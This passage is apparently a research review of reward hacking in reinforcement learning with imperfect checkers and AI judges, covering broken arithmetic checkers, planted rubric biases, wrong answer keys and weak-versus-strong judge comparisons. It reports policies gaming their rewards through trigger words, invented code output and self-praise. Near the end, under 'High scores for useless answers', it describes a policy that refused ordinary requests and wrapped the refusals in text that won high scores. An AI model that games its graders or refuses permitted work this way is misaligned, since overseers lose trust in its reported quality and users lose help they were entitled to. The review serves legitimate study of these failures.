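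Random noise alone doesn't easily explain the fall. Suppose the small model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Then half of any increase in the small model's score is a real increase in the gold score, so the gold score rises more slowly but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The labels contained no random errors, so the harmful mistakes came from what the small models failed to learn.

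*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original experiment varied the number of comparisons but produced no explicit law for the effect of that number.

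### Breaking a perfect checker on purpose

A gold reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment. Egashira and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a task with exact answers: adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect checker, introduced one kind of mistake into it at a time, and tracked true accuracy throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four answers per problem. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems.

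| Mistake added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% | – |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
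| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a *delay*, accuracy lags behind the run with a perfect checker but eventually reaches a similar level. In a *plateau*, it rises but levels off below that level. In a *collapse*, it falls, here almost to zero.

By about step 50, the checker that accepted approximate answers was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Most groups then contained only accepted answers, so their advantages were all zero and the policy plateaued.

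The two keywords had different effects because the models learned, along with each keyword, a whole way of answering. Those rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then did the arithmetic, usually correctly. Those rewarded for "python" wrote code and made up the code's output. Qwen solved 86% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts before training, 90% after training with "Certainly", and 4% after training with "python".

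Systematic rejections did much less damage, even when they were very common. In one test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English, which at first meant almost all right answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy recovered. OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. The policy can learn to avoid these rejections and still solve the problem, but only if some of its right answers are already accepted. If a checker rejected every answer in a subject, the policy could learn nothing from that subject.

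### Which shortcuts do damage

To explain the difference between the keywords, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage a perfect checker would have given the answers that contain the trigger. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A phrase that appears in both right answers and one wrong answer then has a conditional advantage of +0.96, while a phrase that appears only in wrong answers has −0.58.

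They then trained OLMo separately with each of 51 three-word phrases as the trigger, all of which appeared in 5% to 15% of its answers at the start. Four of them show the pattern:

| Phrase the checker always accepts | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
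| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that appeared more often in right answers spread as training reinforced those answers, and they led to plateaus. Phrases that appeared more often in wrong answers either took over or disappeared, depending largely on how common they were. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy rewarded for it learned to repeat the prompt instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" was half as common, and it faded as training reinforced right answers, which contained it less often.

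The initial error rate therefore doesn't predict the outcome. In another test, the researchers halved the range of approximate answers that the checker accepted by allowing errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. This reduced the initial false positive rate but led to lower final accuracy, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that accepting one-sided errors pushed the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

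The same checker can also affect policies differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the mistake that ruined the other two models did not affect it. But accepting approximate answers, which made the other models plateau, made this one collapse at most settings.

A trigger that works only some of the time is less dangerous. When "python" earned a reward in 80% of cases, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the trigger and training was almost normal. A likely reason is that a wrong answer with the trigger then receives an average reward of 0.5, so trying to solve the problem yields a higher reward once the policy succeeds more than half the time.

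Using the perfect checker occasionally also helped. With one use every ten steps, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

The main patterns held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but all the mistakes were artificial and every experiment used the same arithmetic task.

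### Why training can do worse than the cap

The filter formula does not predict a collapse like the one with "python". If a policy gives right answers 20% of the time and wrong answers containing "python" 2% of the time, the formula caps its accuracy at 91%, but Egashira and colleagues saw accuracy fall below 3%.

Li and colleagues attribute such departures to the policy's use of the same parameters for every prompt. An update that makes an answer more likely on one problem also tends to make it more likely on others. If the same wrong answer is rewarded on many problems, the updates reinforce one another, but if it is rewarded on only one, updates from the problems where it is rejected make it less likely.

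Researchers tested the effect of shared mistakes with 64 single-digit multiplication problems and a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the false positive rate fixed. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. After training, 2.5% were wrong if every problem had its own wrong answer, and accuracy was 97%. If all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, 16% were wrong and accuracy was 84%. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made no difference.

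The size of the effect depended heavily on training settings. With a shared wrong answer, results varied widely between runs, and the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell slightly in the median run. With GRPO and groups of eight, that share rose by 66 percentage points.

In another test, the researchers repaired a checker in two ways. One repair removed a wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that it accepted on one problem each. The first repair led to accuracy 8 points higher than the second at one learning rate and 38 points higher at a larger one, even though both removed the same number of errors.

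This may explain the "python" collapse. The keyword earned a reward on every problem, whereas each sum had a different right answer. But the model in this experiment had only about 100,000 parameters and gave two-digit answers, so the mechanism still needs testing in full-sized language models.

### Biases planted in a rubric judge

Open-ended tasks have no perfect checker to add errors to, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to an AI judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature. The four features were particular words, a fixed structure, a tone that included blessings, and praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench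 for medical questions.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and structure on HealthBench, perhaps because those features were too rare there. The table shows when exploitation began in those six runs and how the policy then scored on a separate test of the same skill. Without a planted bias, the scores were 33.3 for instructions and 47.4 for medicine.

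| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed structure | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

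The odds ratio compares how often a feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in successful ones. On both datasets, the policy exploited features with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces these features along with good answers, so they become common early. The order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

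Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage on both datasets. It was also the feature most associated with poor answers, which fits the arithmetic results, where rewarding a feature typical of wrong answers did more harm than rewarding one typical of right answers. Its late appearance shows that a run can look healthy for more than 400 steps before the policy starts exploiting the bias.

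After exploitation began, most features spread quickly, but the fixed structure spread slowly, probably because it was harder to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced it in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

These results show that planted biases can harm training on open-ended tasks as well as arithmetic. They come from one small policy, and the pattern in the odds ratios is based on six runs.

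### Answer keys that copy the model's own errors

Mistakes can be systematic without having a common trigger. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong answer keys, each of which rewards one particular wrong answer. They used a dataset in which the keys were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own wrong answers to math problems. In an earlier study, training on this dataset had seemed to work almost as well as training on correct keys.

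The dataset contained many correct answer keys. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the original checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data using GPT-5 Pro, an automatic checker and manual review, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

They then trained the same Qwen model on these problems. When all the answer keys were wrong, its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than that of a model trained on correct keys, and it did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The average loss in accuracy across the tests grew from 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

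The training reward was on average 149% higher with wrong answer keys than with correct ones, because the policy already tended to give the wrong answers those keys rewarded. Training reinforced those errors and made the policy explore less. When given several attempts per problem, the model solved fewer problems after training than before.

Five changes to the algorithm failed to make up the loss when half the keys were wrong. One of them, Cai's correction for wrong rejections, assumes that mistakes are random.

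Naturally occurring errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang manually corrected 372 of 600 database-query problems, then trained five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters on both versions. The models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original version.

A result from Zhu and Kang complicates the comparison between random and systematic errors. When they replaced the keys with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its level before training, a worse result than when they used the model's own errors as keys. But a random key, once chosen, is a fixed mistake, so the checker rejects the right answer to that question every time. It rewards only lucky guesses. Keys copied from the model at least reward complete answers in the usual format, which may explain why they did less damage.

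### Does the structure of an error matter more than its rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey of 58 studies that the structure of a judge's errors matters more than their rate. Whether training slows, stalls or collapses depends on the structure, and the rate determines how large the loss is in each case. In their account, the most important feature of an error is whether the policy can find and reproduce it.

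Controlled experiments largely support the view that systematic mistakes do more harm than random ones. Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's score on the arithmetic task by 3 points, while accepting every answer that contained "python" lowered it by 85. Li and colleagues varied the false positive rate and the number of problems that shared a wrong answer. The number of problems sharing a wrong answer explained 43% of the variation in how far training favoured accepted wrong answers over right ones, while the false positive rate explained 12%.

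Evidence from less artificial judges supports the same conclusion. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI judge that accepted generic openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs then became "Thought Process:". By contrast, weak tests for short programs inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems, and wrong programs that passed did not become more common over 800 steps. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a checker that accepted too much led to a lower true reward than an exact checker in every repeated run, and a second such checker did more damage.

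However, the survey's categories do not fit all of the evidence. Gupta and Joshi place keys copied from the model's errors among the mistakes that a policy can't exploit. Yet these mistakes seem to fit the survey's own definition of an exploitable error, because the policy was already giving the rewarded wrong answers. These keys offer no shortcut that works on every question, which may be why they lowered performance by about 10 points instead of causing a collapse. The number of prompts that share an error is therefore a more useful distinction than exploitability alone.

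An error isn't harmful just because it is systematic. Rejecting right answers that contained a common formula marker left OLMo at 93.0%, whereas rejecting a random half of right answers left it at 80.0%, because the model could avoid the marker but not the random rejections. The argument that the structure of errors matters more than their rate is strongest for false positives, where the judge accepts wrong answers.

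Error rates also matter more than the contrast between systematic and random mistakes suggests. The "python" trigger ruined training when it always worked but did almost no harm when it worked half the time. The initial frequency of phrases associated with wrong answers helped determine whether they took over. In the arithmetic runs, J fell to nearly zero as the false positive rate climbed to nearly 100%, and the theory of random errors also predicts that learning stops when J reaches zero. An error rate measured before training fails as a forecast because the policy changes that rate during training.

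The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, and several central results came from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Gupta and Joshi compared only the direction of effects because the studies differed too much in other ways to compare their size.

They also left out most work on reward models trained on human preferences. For open-ended answers, the main controlled evidence here comes from the experiments with the gold reward model and the planted rubric biases. Both show that systematic mistakes can reverse progress, but neither included a run with random mistakes at the same rate, so they can't show how much of the harm came from the mistakes being systematic.

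## What happens when only the judge is changed?

Planting a single error in a judge shows what that error does, but real judges make many kinds of mistakes at once. To compare real judges, researchers train the same policy several times and change only the judge, keeping the prompts, algorithm and settings the same. Apart from chance variation between runs, any difference between the trained policies comes from the judge.

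Experiments that change only the judge show that a weak judge can stall training or leave the policy worse than it began. In one experiment, answers that ignored the user's request received high scores, including from judges that had not scored the policy during training.

### A weak and a strong judge for the same rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer open-ended questions. One pair of runs used about 12,500 medical prompts and another used 19,800 science prompts, and every prompt had its own rubric. The two runs in each pair differed only in the judge, which was GPT-4o-mini in one and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open-weight model from OpenAI, in the other.

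The researchers had tested candidate judges on the starting policy's answers to 1,000 prompts per subject. They compared each verdict with the majority vote of a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreed with panel | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
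| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The errors in the table are shares of all verdicts, so the false positive and false negative rates are higher. If the starting policy met 30% of the criteria, which is close to the panel's estimate in medicine, GPT-4o-mini would have accepted about 15% of the unmet medical criteria and rejected 23% of the met ones, for a Youden's J of about 0.62. The same calculation gives GPT-OSS-120B a J of about 0.82. If the mistakes were random, the weaker judge should only have slowed training.

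With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the training reward rose until the end, but the panel's reward for the same answers levelled off. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 by step 250 and then stopped improving. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the two rewards stayed close together throughout.

As a further check, the researchers tested the medical policies on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor a panel member, graded the answers.

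| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

After 50 steps, the policies trained with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B were level, so a short trial would have given a developer no reason to pay for the more expensive judge. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, peaked at step 200, less than halfway through the run, and had lost 19% of its gain by step 450. (The paper's text gives 25%, which doesn't match its scores.) The policy's remaining gain was about three-fifths of the gain from training with GPT-OSS-120B.

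### How much of the reward was undeserved

To measure how much of the new reward the policy had earned, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an *exploitation rate*. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge accepted now but had rejected at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new acceptances that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new acceptances

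Suppose the training judge newly accepts ten criteria of equal weight. All three panel members reject four of them, and two of the three reject one more. The exploitation rate is 40%, because only unanimous rejections count.

On 300 test prompts per subject, the rate under GPT-4o-mini rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Using larger policies did not prevent the rise under the weak judge. In medicine, versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the panel scored their answers higher overall.

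The rise in the share of new acceptances that are undeserved is more informative than its starting level. A judge that accepts many unmet criteria will newly accept some at each checkpoint even if the policy has learned nothing, because the policy's answers vary. Part of the rise may also occur without the policy learning to exploit the judge. Once the policy meets the easier criteria, it has fewer real gains left to make, so undeserved acceptances form a larger share of the new ones even if their number stays the same.

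Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 undeserved acceptances. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%):** The criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some of them, for example by recommending a drug but leaving out the required warning.
- **Unstated content (34.6%):** The judge gave credit for a claim or an explanation that the answer only implied or left out.
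- **Loose matches (29.4%):** The answer covered the right topic, or a related idea, but did not make the specific point.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was almost the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. So the policy doesn't seem to have found one dominant trick, like the word "python" in the arithmetic experiments. It earned more and more credit for answers that nearly met a criterion.

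All the judges checked a whole rubric in one call, which can make a judge more lenient. Using one call probably wasn't the main problem, because checking the criteria one at a time changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

The comparison with experts also shows how far to trust the panel. Medical and science experts had marked about 3,200 criteria per subject as met or unmet. Mahmoud and colleagues scored each model against those marks with macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did as well as the panel that checked it, scoring just over 80. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, was only a few points worse, with 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

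Judges that differed only slightly on ordinary answers thus had very different results when used for training. But the experts marked answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the trained policies, so their marks don't show whether the panel graded the trained policies correctly. The researchers also trained only one policy per judge and subject, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

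### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Asking three leading models to grade every checkpoint is expensive. As a cheaper check, Mahmoud and colleagues propose the *self-internalisation gap*, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, so that the policy can see what graders will look for, and sample ten answers to each prompt. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

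gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.4, and a typical token is about two-thirds as probable without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's answers without the rubric become more like those it would give with it.

This works because the policy can already follow a rubric when it is given one. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when it had the rubric. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached 0.38 without the rubric, about half that score. Answers written with the rubric are therefore a good target that stays roughly fixed during training.

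In each of the four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97) and came nearest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. GPT-4o-mini's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it could not be used to locate the panel's peak. Using the gap to decide when to stop brought only a modest benefit. Across the three sizes of medical policy, stopping where the gap was nearest zero reduced panel reward by at most 0.13%, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward.

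The gap measures how fully the policy has absorbed the rubric. It can't reveal a flaw in the rubric itself.

### When the rubric is at fault

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward the wrong answer if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this separately from judge error. If the training judge and the panel disagree about the same answer and criterion, the judge is probably at fault. The rubric is probably at fault if the panel's preferred answer changes depending on whether it uses the rubric.

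The second test compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the same model before training, using their answers to 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The paper's table of counts, which leaves out ties, gives 86% and 82%.

The panel members also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

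| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training increased the average length of the answers from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The longer answers covered more material but also made more false claims.

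The rubrics encouraged this. About 90% of their weight was for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% was for avoiding faults such as false statements. A rubric's writer can list the facts that a good answer should include, but not every way in which an answer might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of content criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the criteria about avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

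This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers didn't train a policy on more balanced rubrics. The size of the reversal may also depend on the panel's instructions for grading without a rubric, which included rating conciseness separately and putting a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors.

On HealthBench prompts, the reversal was much weaker. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. Grading without the rubrics, the panel rated the trained model only 0.24 points lower overall than the untrained model, and it preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts that didn't end in a tie. The policy's HealthBench score rose by about 0.10 over the same training. That score comes from a rubric too, so it can rise while graders without a rubric see no improvement.

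Using a better judge reduced the harm from training but did not fix the rubric. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.3 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by about 1 point with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.7 and 0.3 points, respectively.

### Other pairs of judges

Some of these results hold for a different policy. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the answers every 20 steps. On difficult HealthBench prompts, GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then dropped to about 28%. On science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Yang and colleagues point out that a grader that was stricter by a fixed amount would give lower scores throughout training, but wouldn't make them start to fall.

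Their remedy kept the same judge but removed a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each step, so that the policy couldn't rely on any one criterion. This raised Claude's average score late in training by up to 7 points. Their experiment confirms the decline under GPT-4o-mini, but they didn't train with a stronger judge, so it doesn't show whether replacing GPT-4o-mini would help.

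That benefit can be small. Zhang and colleagues trained two policies with fewer than 2 billion parameters, using either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the much stronger GPT-OSS-20B as the rubric judge. They repeated each run and had GPT-OSS-120B score the results from 0 to 1 on four tests. When the judge explained its reasoning before giving a true-or-false verdict, training with the stronger judge led to a higher average score in seven of eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.032. It did so in only three of eight when the judge gave its verdict first.

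Other comparisons also found little or no advantage in a larger judge. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a policy trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge performed about as well as policies trained with a 235-billion-parameter judge or a leading proprietary model. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge scored higher (0.643) than one trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge (0.594).

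### Five judges with known scores

With only two judges, it is hard to tell whether accuracy or some other difference between them explains the result. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared five. It first measured how well many judges could tell correct answers from incorrect ones, then used some of them in training.

The VerifyBench test has 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from a pool of 22 models. The judge sees the question, a reference answer and one of the two answers, and decides whether that answer is correct. At least two people checked every answer. A second test, VerifyBench-Hard, has 1,000 answers on which five strong models split three to two.

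| Judge | VerifyBench accuracy | Youden's J | VerifyBench-Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.22 | 33.9% |
| Math-Verify (fixed rules) | 67.0% | 0.34 | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | 72.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 0.90 | 84.3% |

Exactly half of the VerifyBench answers are correct, so J is twice the accuracy minus one. VerifyBench-Hard isn't balanced, and a judge that rejected every answer would score 70.9%. Qwen3-4B barely beats that. Llama's 33.9% is close to the 29.1% it would get by accepting every answer.

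Math-Verify's low VerifyBench score understates how well it judges mathematical answers. It was right on 85.6% of numerical answers and 75.6% of mathematical expressions, but did little better than chance on multiple-choice and text answers.

Yan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 103,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO with 16 answers per question and a different judge in each run. They tested the policy on three sets of mathematics problems with known answers. Using GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B as the judge produced large gains. Judges with low VerifyBench scores produced much smaller gains, and training with them sometimes left the policy less accurate than at the start.

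All five judges had a positive J on the benchmark, so random mistakes at those rates would have slowed training without reversing it. Yan and colleagues blame biased rewards. The weak judges may have made systematic mistakes that the policy learned to trigger. Their J may also have been lower on the policy's answers than on the benchmark's, which came from other models. Yan and colleagues did not look for reward hacking, so they can't distinguish these explanations.

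In a second experiment, the model in training could not exploit the judge because it never received the judge's verdicts. The researchers had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct write 64 solutions to each problem in two training sets, kept the ones that a given judge accepted, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate them. The judge could therefore affect the result only through the quality of the solutions it accepted. The model trained on solutions chosen by GPT-OSS-20B did better on all three tests than one trained on solutions chosen by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had scored 73.1% on VerifyBench.

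These experiments only weakly support the idea that a judge with a higher test score trains a better policy. They use one policy per training method, and the paper shows the results as curves without giving final scores. They also provide little evidence about preference judgments, because every judge could consult a reference answer. When Yan and colleagues removed the reference answer, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 74.4%.

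### Similar agreement, opposite results

For open-ended answers, a judge's test score can be a much poorer guide. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a set of judges to imitate one reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Their design follows OpenAI's earlier experiment with a gold reward model.

GPT-OSS-120B, the reference judge, scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. Some of these models learned to give a score immediately, while others, the *reasoning judges*, learned to reason first. The researchers trained the reasoning judges to copy the reference judge's written reasoning and scores, then used reinforcement learning to reward scores close to the reference judge's.

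Liu and colleagues tested the judges by measuring how well each agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on 738 other answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied here by 100, so 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. They then used each judge to train policies on about 117,000 new prompts for up to 1,200 steps, starting from three models including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-OSS-120B graded the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

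| Training judge | Agreement | Reference judge's view of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.82 | Better at first, then worse |
| 14B, immediate score, with rubrics | 89.72 | Better at first, then worse |
| 4B, reasoning not copied | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning not copied | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning copied | 85.94 | Kept improving |
| 8B, reasoning copied | 89.34 | Kept improving |

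Most policies trained with immediate-score judges ended up with the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the reference judge rated them lower and lower. With larger judges, the reference judge's ratings peaked higher and declined later, but they still declined. A KL penalty didn't prevent the decline at any of the four strengths the researchers tried with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

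The policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that had copied the reference judge's reasoning also got almost perfect scores from their own judges. But their scores from the reference judge rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

Agreement with the reference judge doesn't explain the difference in results. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges were less than one point apart in agreement, yet one led to reward hacking and the other to excellent scores from the reference judge. The judge with the highest agreement, at 89.72, had rubrics written by the reference judge, and the policies trained with it still got worse.

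Liu and colleagues trained three 8-billion-parameter judges on short, medium and long reasoning, which averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Longer reasoning led to higher agreement and better-rated policies. When they repeated the main comparison with judges that chose between two answers, the reference judge again preferred the policy trained with the reasoning judge.

### High scores for useless answers

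Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring answers and found that the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge had learned to decline ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text that led the judge to approve of it. It did this in all of the roughly 100 answers they inspected.

The reference judge's instructions already told it to look for manipulative answers and mark them down severely. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular pattern, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to recognise it.

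The answers also misled a judge from outside the experiment. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, and 39.1% on a set of difficult prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, used somewhat different tricks and scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult prompts. Those scores put it almost level with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. The Qwen policies trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge scored lower there.

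One explanation is that the judges that copied GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning also copied its weaknesses, so a trick that worked on them would also work on GPT-OSS-120B. The other judges would have had different weaknesses, and GPT-OSS-120B could detect answers that exploited those. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that reasoning helped only when the judge had learned it from the reference judge.

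It also fits a result that seems to contradict theirs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that reasoning judges were more accurate, but that policies trained with judges that answered immediately were rated higher in seven of eight matched settings. The reference judge in that study also answered immediately. In both studies, then, the reference judge gave its highest ratings to policies trained with the same kind of judge as itself.

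A judge-based benchmark can also miss damage from a known bias. Wang and colleagues planted a self-praise bias that made a policy worse at following instructions, yet that policy scored 2 points higher on Arena-Hard than one trained without the bias. They suggest that the Arena-Hard grader may also have favored the habits the policy had learned. But the same bias lowered the Arena-Hard score of a policy trained on medical questions.

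### What a model can't settle as the reference

In experiments with rubrics, answer keys and imitation judges, changing only the judge determined whether a policy kept improving on the chosen measure or instead stalled or declined. In the experiments on open-ended answers, the training reward rose whichever judge was used, so researchers could not detect the stall or decline from the reward alone.

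None of the three studies shows which property of a judge is responsible for the effect. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B changes the judge's accuracy, leniency and stylistic preferences all at once.

The studies also do not show that people would prefer the open-ended answers of a policy trained with a better judge. Yan and colleagues measured their policies against known answers, but only in mathematics. The other two teams used language models as the reference. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against experts, but not on answers that a policy had optimised to please a judge, which are the kind on which GPT-OSS-120B failed.

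GPT-OSS-120B was used in both studies of open-ended answers, with different results. There was no sign of growing exploitation when it was the strong rubric judge, but as the reference for the imitation judges, it gave top marks to answers that ignored the request. The rubric runs had a KL penalty and ended before step 500. The main imitation runs had no KL penalty, and the sharp rise in scores came only after step 700. The step counts aren't strictly comparable, but the rubric runs may have been too short for the policy to learn to exploit the same weakness.

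## Why can a more accurate judge train a worse model?

A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. It depends on which answers are in the test, and it does not measure how far apart the judge scores them. A judge that ranks every pair correctly can still make training slow if it gives almost the same score to all the answers a policy is likely to write.

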